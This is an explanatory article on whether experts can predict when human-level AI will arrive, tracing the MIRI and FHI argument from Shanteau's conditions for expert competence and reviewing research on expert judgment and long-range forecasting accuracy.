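# Can AI researchers predict when human-level AI will arrive? The argument from Shanteau's conditions for expert competence

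## Why did early MIRI and FHI researchers distrust experts' dates for AI?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive work. People were predicting when it would arrive before the field had a name. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would pass for human about 30% of the time in a typed conversation, now called the Turing test. Since then, predictions from computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have ranged from very soon to never.

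Between 2012 and 2014, a few researchers argued that predicted dates for human-level AI deserve little trust, even when they come from leading AI scientists. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. Both institutes studied the dangers of advanced AI, and the date mattered to them because preparing for a machine due in ten years is different from preparing for one due in a hundred.

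Early MIRI and FHI researchers were struck by how sure the forecasters sounded and how little they agreed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, called the predictions "as confident as they are diverse". In the past forecasts they examined, gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Dates that far apart cannot all be right, and the forecasters' confidence does not help us tell which to believe.

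### Forecasts, medians and calibration

A timeline forecast gives a date for human-level AI, such as 2040, or a probability that it will exist by some date, such as 10% by 2030. The argument about timelines does not apply to predictions without dates, such as the claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.

A single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters give several dates, each with a probability. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide from 2014 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, lists results from several polls in this form. In one that FHI ran in 2011, the middle answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. The 50% date is the median forecast, meaning the forecaster thinks AI is as likely to come before it as after it. Reports often quote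 only that date, as "experts expect AI in 2050", and leave out the 122-year range between the 10% and 90% dates.

An expert survey puts such questions to many researchers and usually reports the median, which here means the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went out to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analysts then fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and combine the curves into one, and that both steps require judgment. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the median result of the 2023 round as a 25% chance in the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. Some respondents expected AI within a few years and others in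 hundreds of years, a disagreement that the median doesn't show.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply, so about eight in ten of the things they call 80% likely come true. Likewise, their 80% ranges for dates should contain the true date about eight times in ten. An overconfident forecaster's ranges are too narrow and miss more often. A weather forecaster can check their calibration over hundreds of daily rain forecasts, but someone who forecasts human-level AI is predicting a single event, and nobody can score the forecast until it is no longer useful.

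### The argument

The MIRI and FHI researchers drew on the psychology of expertise, above all on the psychologist James Shanteau, who in 1992 listed features of a task that help or hinder the people who try to become good at it. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. How well experts perform depends mainly on the nature of their task.
2. The tasks at which experts do well share certain characteristics. For example, the experts find out quickly whether they were right, and they can break the problem into parts.
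3. Forecasting the arrival of human-level AI lacks nearly all of these characteristics.
4. So experts' dates for human-level AI are probably poor, however much the experts know about AI.
5. So anyone who uses those dates, the experts included, should allow for a much wider range of outcomes.

In the talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2012), a research fellow at FHI, picked out three of Shanteau's ten conditions as among the most important: whether experts agree, whether the problem can be broken into smaller ones and, "towering above all else", whether feedback is available. A chess player who misjudges a position may lose the game within the hour and can go back over the mistake. A researcher who predicted in 1970 that AI would arrive by 2000 had to wait thirty years to learn of the error, and by then had few working years left to apply the lesson. Armstrong and Sotala found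 that only one condition clearly favoured the forecasters: everybody expects forecasts to be wrong sometimes.

Their second reason for doubt was the kind of work that AI might need. Some achievements take what they called grind, which means they get done if enough people work on them for long enough. Armstrong's example was a Hollywood blockbuster, whose completion one can estimate from how long earlier films took and how far they overran. Other achievements take insight, an idea that nobody has had yet. The usual example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the prime numbers that was still unsolved when Armstrong spoke. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would settle it.

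Many forecasts of the time treated AI as grind without defending the choice. Forecasters extended Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year when a computer would match the brain in operations per second, and predicted AI for that year. The trend could supply a date for the hardware, but it could not show that anyone would know how to turn the hardware into a mind. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) pointed out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that readers still have to take the expert's word that this much computing power will lead to AI, so the forecast depends on judgment despite its apparent calculation.

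Armstrong and Sotala argued that disagreement among experts is itself a reason to discount their views. We listen to experts because their training and experience should lead them to correct views. If people with the same training reach opposite views, they reasoned, then the views do not come from the training. But one camp might have understood the evidence better, in which case the disagreement shows only that somebody is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reply that outsiders have no special skill at telling which camp that is, so they need some objective sign, such as a good record on earlier predictions or a willingness to make claims that could be proved false. In 2012, very few forecasters of human-level AI had much of a record.

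The last step, from poor dates to wider uncertainty, assumes that people's ranges are too narrow to begin with, which is not among Shanteau's conditions. An expert who already says "somewhere between 5 and 100 years" may not need to widen that range, even if they are bad at forecasting. Armstrong supplied the missing premise by claiming that experts are always overconfident. He also argued from modesty that anyone who names 2040 and means it is saying that all the experts with other dates are wrong, and would need extraordinary evidence to say so. A wider range requires fewer of them to be wrong.

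### Where it appeared

Armstrong wrote the 2012 paper with Kaj Sotala of MIRI for *Beyond AI: Artificial Dreams*, a volume from the University of West Bohemia in Pilsen. He gave the talk that year at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference. Earlier in the programme, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made the related point that people's opinions are not strong evidence. In the 2014 paper, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh repeated the argument more briefly and added case studies of five famous predictions.

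On 15 May 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, brought the argument to a wider readership in a blog post titled *When Will AI Be Created?* According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he held that predicting human-level AI is the kind of task experts are typically bad at. He also suspected that surveys of experts were of little use, because optimists were more likely to end up in the sample. He thought extrapolating from hardware would probably fail as well, since software looked like the bottleneck. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than thirty years, or that it would take more than a hundred.

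Muehlhauser thought forecasters could do better, and the same summary lists ways to improve, including stating predictions as numbers, pooling many people's forecasts and naming concrete signposts to watch for. In a later study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, he suggested forecasting what machines will be able to do rather than how they will do it, partly because economic incentives affect capabilities more strongly than technical methods.

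### Unreliable, or worthless?

The researchers did not always draw the same conclusion from the argument, but their published conclusions were moderate. Armstrong and Sotala ended by calling for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction", and the 2014 paper called timeline predictions "likely unreliable". Neither paper recommended discarding expert judgment. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that in a field as hard as AI, judgment that comes from years of related work may be the best tool available, and that non-experts should not confidently reject it out of hand.

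Armstrong was blunter in a comment on an internet forum, calling the use of expert opinion to establish AI timelines "nearly worthless". The criticism applied only to dates. In the same comment, Armstrong considered some claims about what AI would be like and how dangerous it could be far more solid, because they depended more on arguments than on anyone's expertise.

The two conclusions differ on how much a survey of experts should count. On the moderate view, a survey with a median of 2040 is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and it would be a mistake to plan as though 2020 and 2090 were impossible. If expert opinion is nearly worthless, the survey should hardly change anyone's estimate.

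Shanteau's conditions support the moderate view better. They separate tasks where experts tend to do well from tasks where they tend to do badly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* objected in 2014 that the list doesn't show how much harder AI timelines are to predict than other things, or how accurate experts are under any given mix of conditions. Someone with a rough idea of how well people predict in general can use the list to lower that estimate for AI, but not to decide by how much.

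Concluding that the experts' forecasts are "nearly worthless", and not just "worse than usual", requires evidence of how the experts have performed. Armstrong and Sotala thought they had some, since the experts' forecasts in their collection looked just like the non-experts'. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction and not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake. The harsher conclusion lost its most direct support, but the argument from the nature of the task had never depended on that finding.

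### How wide, and in which direction?

To judge how uncertain AI forecasts should be, Armstrong looked at the timeline forecasts he considered the best of their kind, which were for whole brain emulation. This would involve slicing and scanning a brain, then running a model of it on a computer. Researchers in that field had divided the project into parts, stated their assumptions and given reasons to think it needed a lot of routine work but no great new insight. When Armstrong's colleague Anders Sandberg simulated the arrival date under three scenarios, the probability was spread over the entire century. Armstrong argued that most other forecasts, being less careful, should be at least as uncertain.

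An audience member asked whether this meant that AI would probably come later than people thought. Armstrong answered that uncertainty should grow in both directions, because someone might find a crucial insight tomorrow that made the problem easy. His own 80% estimate, which he said was not fully formalised, was "something like 5 to 100 years", or 2017 to 2112 counting from 2012.

Doubt about experts' dates for AI makes both an early and a very late arrival more likely than a forecaster had thought, so "experts cannot predict AI" does not mean "AI is a long way off". Suppose that in 2012 a forecaster gave 2030 to 2050 as an 80% range and split the remaining 20% evenly, so that AI before 2030 had a 10% chance. If the forecaster then adopts Armstrong's range, which starts in 2017, and splits the remainder in the same way, AI has a 10% chance of arriving before 2017. The chance of AI before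 2030 must be higher than 10%, because it also includes the years from 2017 to 2030.

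## When do experts become reliable, according to Shanteau?

By the time Shanteau published his list, psychologists had studied experts for decades and held two opposite views of them. Researchers who studied judgment and decision-making found that experts made flawed decisions, in part because they relied on mental shortcuts. Cognitive scientists, who study how people perceive, remember and solve problems, found that experts were competent and differed from novices in nearly every aspect of their thinking.

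Both groups had good evidence. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein traced the sceptical view to Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about twenty studies. The studies compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. The admiring view grew out of research on chess. Grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, which mediocre players often did not consider, and later researchers estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces.

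In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that decision researchers and cognitive scientists were both right, but only about the kinds of expert they had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at professions that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had looked at fields whose subject matter stays constant, such as physics.

According to Shanteau's Theory of Expert Competence, competence depends on five things: enough knowledge of the field, the psychological traits that go with being an expert, the cognitive skills to make tough decisions, the ability to use suitable decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Only the first four belong to the person, so someone knowledgeable and clear-headed can still perform badly at an unsuitable task. Shanteau devoted his 1992 paper to task characteristics because earlier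 researchers had paid them too little attention.

### Which professions did well?

Shanteau counted people as experts if they were recognized "within their profession" as having the skills to perform at the highest level. This definition doesn't require accuracy, so an expert can perform badly. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) instead define expertise as superior performance that a person can reproduce. By their standard, a celebrated stock-picker who cannot keep beating the market is not an expert at picking stocks.

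Shanteau's definition is closer to the situation of someone deciding whom to believe, because they can see a person's reputation but usually not their accuracy. Reputation and accuracy may have little to do with each other. Bolger (1995) warned in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* that salary, professional qualifications, number of publications and media profile may not reflect ability very well.

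Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many professions. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some tasks and badly at others.

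Most of the experts on the poor list have to judge what people are like or what they will do. Shanteau looked for other characteristics of tasks that separated the two lists. Because he drew his conditions from these professions, the professions cannot also be used to test those conditions.

### The ten conditions

Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions as ten pairs, citing Shanteau as well as Kahneman and Klein. A "stimulus" here is whatever the expert has to examine, such as a soil sample, a patient or a share price.

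| Condition | Good side | Poor side |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | What the expert examines holds still | It keeps changing |
| Things or behaviour | The decision is about things | The decision is about behaviour |
| Agreement on stimuli | Experts agree about what they are examining | They disagree about it |
| Predictability | Higher | Lower |
| Expected errors | People expect some errors | People expect few |
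| Repetition | The same task comes up again and again | Each task is unique |
| Feedback | Available | Unavailable |
| Objective analysis | Available | Experts have only subjective analysis |
| Decomposition | The problem splits into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids | Common | Rare |

**Static stimuli.** Experts can work out which features went with which result when what they are examining doesn't change. A grain inspector can look at the same sample twice, but someone trading shares online has to interpret information that keeps changing, and Bolger notes that it may arrive too fast to process even with help. Still, people become very good at judging fires and weather, which change constantly.

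**Things or behaviour.** An admissions officer predicting how an applicant will do at college sees grades and an essay, but not the illness or change of interests that may matter more. Larrick and Feiler explain that many hidden factors determine human behaviour, and credit Shanteau with the point that novices and experts differ little in how well they predict it. Two applicants who look the same on paper can do very differently at college, so the officer learns little from seeing many applicants.

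**Agreement on stimuli.** Two chess masters will agree about where the pieces stand, even if they disagree about who is winning. In clinical psychology, what a clinician should look for may be unclear or keep changing, which Bolger suggests is one reason clinicians improve so little with experience. If two clinicians describe the same patient differently, they cannot easily pool their cases or correct each other. Armstrong summarizes this condition as whether experts agree, which is broader because it also covers their conclusions.

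**Predictability.** Nobody can become good at calling a fair coin, because there is nothing to learn. Some people will have a run of correct calls, but we can't use it to predict how well they will do on their next ten. Bolger gives long-range weather forecasting as a real example of a task that nobody can do well, however long they practise.

**Expected errors.** One reason expecting errors helps may be that people learn by trying things and seeing what fails, and they try less when failure has serious consequences. Larrick and Feiler compare learning from life with learning from a video game, in which a player who misjudges a jump can start again at once. Doctors can face severe penalties for errors, and fear of one kind of error can lead to another. According to Bolger, doctors who practise so as to avoid lawsuits are likely to diagnose too much illness and then treat too much of it.

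Shanteau expects experts to do better when their task is repetitive. A weather forecaster faces much the same question every day, whereas a lawyer's cases differ in ways that make it hard to draw general rules from them. But people don't learn from repetition if they have no reason to pay attention. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a study of blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than other people when they judged how often certain hands come up.

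**Feedback.** A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow soon finds out whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler report that when American meteorologists gave a 90% chance, it rained about 90% of the time. Life insurance underwriters, who decide whom to insure, may wait twenty years to learn that they misjudged an applicant. Wright and colleagues add that firms assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgments match those of their seniors. A trainee can therefore learn to agree with the seniors without anyone finding out whether the seniors are right.

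**Objective analysis.** A soil judge who estimates the composition of a sample can compare the estimate with a laboratory analysis. Psychiatrists have no comparable standard, so they have trouble telling whether they are improving. Shanteau lists soil judges among the experts who perform well, but in a 1984 experiment, Gaeth and Shanteau found that expert soil judges took account of materials that were irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make. Bolger could not attribute this to a lack of feedback, since the analyses are easy to get. He suggested that the same materials might matter in other tasks that soil judges often do, and that the judges kept considering them out of habit.

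**Decomposition.** Few people can say offhand how likely they are to draw two aces in a row from a pack of cards, but most can work out that the chance is 4 in 52 for the first ace and then 3 in 51 for the second. Multiplying these gives 1 in 221. Splitting a problem this way spares people the arithmetic they are bad at, and can also expose parts they can check separately.

There is little evidence, however, that breaking a problem into parts makes forecasts more accurate. In a 1988 study, Wright and other colleagues asked people for the probabilities of simple events and combined the answers mechanically. The results were no better calibrated than the same people's direct guesses about the combined events. One explanation is that the estimates of the parts were biased and combining them made the bias larger. Another is that the researchers divided the problem in a way that did not suit the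 people answering. In the card example, everyone knows how to divide the problem and the right number for each part, which is seldom true of a forecast.

**Decision aids.** Forecasters at the US National Weather Service start from the output of statistical techniques and then apply their own judgment. For some categories of weather, their forecasts were more accurate than those of the statistical techniques available. Aids help because people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 demonstration in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test scores. Goldberg then built a statistical model of each clinician, using only that clinician's own diagnoses, and tried it on new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they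 applied the clinicians' own approach in the same way every time.

### Moving to the good side

According to Shanteau, a field moves from the poor side of the table to the good side as it improves. Metalworking is a plausible example, because modern metallurgists can measure what is in their metal and early steelmakers could not. The field's measurements, decision aids and experts developed together.

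Some conditions are easier to change than others. People can invent a decision aid or keep a record of their forecasts, but they can do little to make share prices more predictable or patients more alike. An individual can also do better than the field. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters break their problem down as far as possible and train on related tasks that do provide feedback.

Experts also don't have to collect all the feedback themselves. Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn collectively too, so medical students learn the results of thousands of past studies before they see patients. A doctor can then be good at treating a disease she has rarely seen. This only works if someone has tested the knowledge being passed on. Doctors passed on bloodletting for centuries, even though it harmed their patients.

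### Two requirements for skilled intuition

Ten conditions are a lot to apply, and some overlap. For example, a repetitive task usually offers more feedback than a unique one. Kahneman and Klein arrived at a shorter list. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied professionals with remarkably good intuitions. They set out to map their disagreement about when to trust a professional's intuition and found that they mostly agreed.

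They started from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings stored information to mind, and the information supplies the answer. For this to work, two things must be true:

- The environment must be valid, which means that the cues available to the judge are reliably connected to what happens.
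- The judge must have had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

The firefighters Klein studied met both requirements. A burning building is very likely to show some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. The commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and acted on it if they thought it would. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to choose between two options.

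In another study, nurses in intensive care for newborn babies could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and uncovered a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Infected babies showed signs that nurses could learn, and these nurses had seen enough cases to learn them.

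A stock trader may have as much experience as the nurses but has few valid cues to learn. If public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein therefore see much less reason to trust a trader's hunch about a share than a nurse's about a baby.

An environment can be valid even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players cannot know the next card, but good play reliably improves their chances, and they get enough practice to learn what good play is. People also need relevant practice to become reliable in a valid environment. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who may have decades of experience, but none with a burning skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat protection.

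It can be hard to tell how valid an environment is. Kahneman and Klein rated the validity of long-term political forecasting as close to zero, largely because of a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. About fifteen years after the study began, it was clear that highly educated experts had forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein inferred that the experts failed because the task was impossible. They may be right, but they could draw that inference only because the forecasts had been scored. In a field without such a record, the claim that the environment is invalid needs other support.

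### Intuition and confidence

Kahneman and Klein's two requirements apply to intuitive judgments, which come to mind without the person working through the reasons. They do not establish how far to trust a forecast built from data and stated assumptions. When the available cues predict outcomes only weakly, intuition suffers more than calculation, because a formula can detect those cues and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, in which mechanical predictions were more accurate than human ones in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. The formulas were still often wrong. They also need a body of similar past cases, which someone forecasting a unique event does not have.

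Kahneman learned early on not to trust the experts who seem most certain. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, partly by interviewing them. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling of certainty returned with each new candidate.

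Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good the information is. Several weak, redundant pieces of evidence can make a person very sure. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. But Klein had found that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to make judgments outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein connect this caution with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. So the experts whose confidence is most informative tend to be those who already work under good conditions.

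### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

The table separates tasks only by whether they give feedback. But feedback can also mislead, and then more experience makes a person worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments "wicked". He gave the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of these patients then fell ill because he had infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

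Less dramatic versions are common. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, about a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. Those customers leave small tips, and the waiter concludes that the guesses were right. Hiring managers have a related problem. They see how the people they hired turned out but seldom hear about those they rejected, so they will probably never know if the rejected candidates would have done just as well.

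Weather forecasters avoid the waiter's trap because forecasting rain does not make it rain. Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly than Kahneman and Klein do, to include feedback that is late or ambiguous. The difference matters because a person whose feedback is merely late remains ignorant but may know it, while the physician had no reason to doubt himself because his feedback looked excellent.

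### Are the experts answering their own kind of question?

Fergus Bolger and George Wright had proposed another pair of requirements in 1994, after reviewing studies of expert judgment. By their count, experts performed well in six studies and poorly in nine. As Wright and colleagues later restated the proposal, experts perform well when a task is high in both learnability and ecological validity, and poorly when it is low in either.

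Learnability is the degree to which people can learn to make good judgments about the subject, given the data, models and feedback they have. It largely overlaps with Kahneman and Klein's two requirements combined. A task has ecological validity, in Bolger and Wright's sense, if it matches the experts' job, meaning that it falls within their professional experience and lets them answer in terms they normally use. This differs from Kahneman and Klein's "validity", which describes the world that the expert is trying to predict.

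The second idea is a partial defence of experts, because a poor result on an unfamiliar task, or in an unfamiliar answer format, may not show how good they are at their work. The format alone can affect results. In one experiment, 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they stated probabilities than when they gave odds. But familiar questions do not help experts if the task cannot be learned. When Wright and others tested life underwriters on the risks of various causes of death, they tried to match the questions to the underwriters' work, and the underwriters still did little better than students.

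If a task is not learnable and there is no standard to check the answers against, Wright and colleagues would insist only that the expert's probabilities be coherent, or consistent with one another. Coherent probabilities may still be badly off, which they compare to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long and so gives consistent but wrong measurements. Incoherence is a bad sign because, like an elastic rule, the expert does not give consistent answers.

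### Good at one task, poor at the next

Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for the mixed record of the nurses, physicians and auditors who appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Such people have skill at some of their profession's tasks and little or none at others. An auditor may be good at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe a firm, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Kahneman and Klein believe most professions are like this.

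Experts can be reliable at one task and unreliable at another that sounds the same. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can reliably estimate what a company's shares should be worth from its earnings and from how the market prices other companies. But the same knowledge of the company doesn't let the analyst reliably predict whether the share price will now rise or fall, because the market has already taken analysts' estimates into account.

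Kahneman thought this helps explain why professionals become overconfident. They often get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, which gives them good reason to feel competent. They then apply the same knowledge to long-term questions, where their feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and feel just as competent. Neither they nor the people who consult them can easily tell where the skill stops. An AI researcher who is often right about which experiment will work next month could be in the same position when forecasting the next thirty years.

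## How well have these conditions been tested?

Shanteau worked out his conditions by comparing professions whose performance he already knew. To test them properly, researchers would pick new tasks, ask people who don't know the results to rate each task on the ten conditions, and then check whether the ratings predict how accurate the experts are. None of the studies below did that. Some test one or two conditions, and others score long-range forecasts without considering the conditions, so readers have to work out what the results mean for the list.

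### Weather forecasters at different tasks

If performance depends mainly on the task, experts' accuracy should vary more between tasks than between experts. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, tested this with forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurate its forecasts were.

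The forecasters were highly accurate and mostly agreed with one another. They beat a forecasting model in operational use and did about as well as a linear regression, a formula that gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. Stewart and colleagues attribute the accuracy partly to high-quality information and guidance from a computer model. Weather forecasters have been less accurate at predicting hail, which also suggests that their performance depends on the task.

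This is direct but limited evidence for the first step of the MIRI and FHI argument. Both tasks offer quick feedback and plenty of repetition, so comparing them can't show what happens when these are missing. The study also included only experts, and differences between people look small when everyone in the sample is good.

In a more varied group, accuracy depends a good deal on the person. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes four forecasting tournaments, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in which thousands of people predicted political events. Each year the organisers put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. The superforecasters then became more accurate still, which would be surprising if they had merely been lucky. Another group of researchers found that they beat US intelligence analysts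 by roughly 30% on the same questions. None of them specialised in the tournament's subjects, which were too varied for anyone to master. So people can differ in skill even at a task that is hard enough to limit how well anyone does.

### Why formulas beat the judges they copy

Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had to say whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using the 11 scales of a personality test. He could mark their answers because other people had already assigned each of the 861 patients to one of the two categories. From each clinician's diagnoses, he estimated how much weight the clinician gave to each scale, and turned the weights into a formula. The formulas were more accurate than the clinicians. A later review of many such studies, by Karelaia and Hogarth, strongly supported both this result and Kahneman and Klein's explanation that the clinicians were inconsistent.

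Doctors show the same inconsistency. In a study that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, without being told that five of the cases appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, a doctor's two estimates for the same patient differed by more than 20 percentage points.

Goldberg's result is good evidence for one of Shanteau's conditions, the use of decision aids. In comparisons between professions, a link between aids and accuracy might only show that well-understood subjects are easier, because aids are common in those subjects. Goldberg's study avoids this problem because the patients, the information and the clinician's own approach all stayed the same, and the formula still improved the diagnoses. It worked because the clinicians had some skill to begin with, whereas a formula copied from a judge with no skill would consistently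 repeat that judge's mistakes.

### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Kahneman and Klein based their low opinion of long-term political forecasting largely on Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which followed a project of almost twenty years. Collins explains in a chapter of the same title that Tetlock gave each participant three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

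The experts did badly, though less badly than is often claimed. They struggled to beat people from other fields, and also a simple rule that extrapolated from how often such events had happened before. But in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), Tetlock complains that reviewers exaggerated the failure. The 2005 study did not show that experts do no better than chance, and it had almost no data on forecasts beyond five years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser found that only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by the time Tetlock published. He also found that accuracy fell less than he had assumed between the short-term forecasts and those for three to five years.

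In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had also collected some forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. They covered nuclear weapons and borders. Forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion, and the probability that a region would secede or a boundary would move. Tetlock and his co-authors chose these topics because such changes happen slowly and have known causes, so forecasters would have a chance of predicting them.

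Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than other well-educated forecasters. Specialists in borders and secession did not. The averages for the 25-year forecasts show the difference:

| Topic | Forecasters | Average probability given to changes that happened | Average probability given to changes that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 72% | 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 52% | 13% |
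| Borders and secession | Specialists | 37% | 14% |
| Borders and secession | Others | 41% | 14% |

Tetlock and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over all three time horizons, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057, a difference between small and medium by psychologists' usual standard (a Cohen's d of 0.40). On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference.

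The specialists' success rests on very few people and events. Four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three countries on the list declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The same countries appear at several time horizons, so the 126 scores in the statistical test contain much less information than 126 independent scores would. The specialists still did better when Tetlock and colleagues left out countries that were easy to dismiss, such as Sweden and Brazil, and looked only at harder cases, including the three countries that did test a bomb.

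These results fit poorly with Shanteau's list. Both topics concern the behaviour of governments, and nobody making a 25-year forecast in 1997 had received feedback on a series of earlier ones. Someone scoring the two topics against the list would probably have rated them similarly, yet expertise helped with only one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the underlying science, since people know far more about what it takes to build a bomb than about what causes borders to change. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

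One specialist's notes from 1997 show the kind of knowledge that helped. The specialist wrote that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred most of them, and that the places to worry about were South Asia and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues think the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgments: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its existence is under threat, and whether allies or enemies could persuade or force it to stop. If so, the specialists could make good 25-year forecasts without long-range feedback because they could reason from a few stable facts.

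The same forecasters also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years. The proliferation specialists said 5%, and the others said 13%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether the specialists understood the risk or the world was lucky.

### Forecasts of technology

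In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American analytics firm, led a much larger exercise for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and managed to check 1,055 against later events.

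*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, a 2013 journal article by Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and colleagues, examined nine attributes of each forecast, including the field of technology and where the forecast came from. Only the type of method and the time range made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

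Forecasts that came from consulting experts had the highest number of predicted events that happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting the date. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. That is discouraging for timeline forecasts, which are about when. The experts' advantage may also be partly an illusion, because they can get a high success rate by predicting things that were very likely anyway.

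Muehlhauser pointed out that nearly all the past forecasts he examined lacked a simple rival forecast of the same events, such as a continuation of the trend, so nobody knows how hard the questions were. The analysts found that six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guesses, but Muehlhauser did not find their model of a random guess convincing. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, either. Forecasters extend trends when there is a trend to extend, so the quantitative methods may have had the easier questions. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, on predictions made ten or more years ahead in technology, economics, demographics and other fields, and found its results hard to learn from too.

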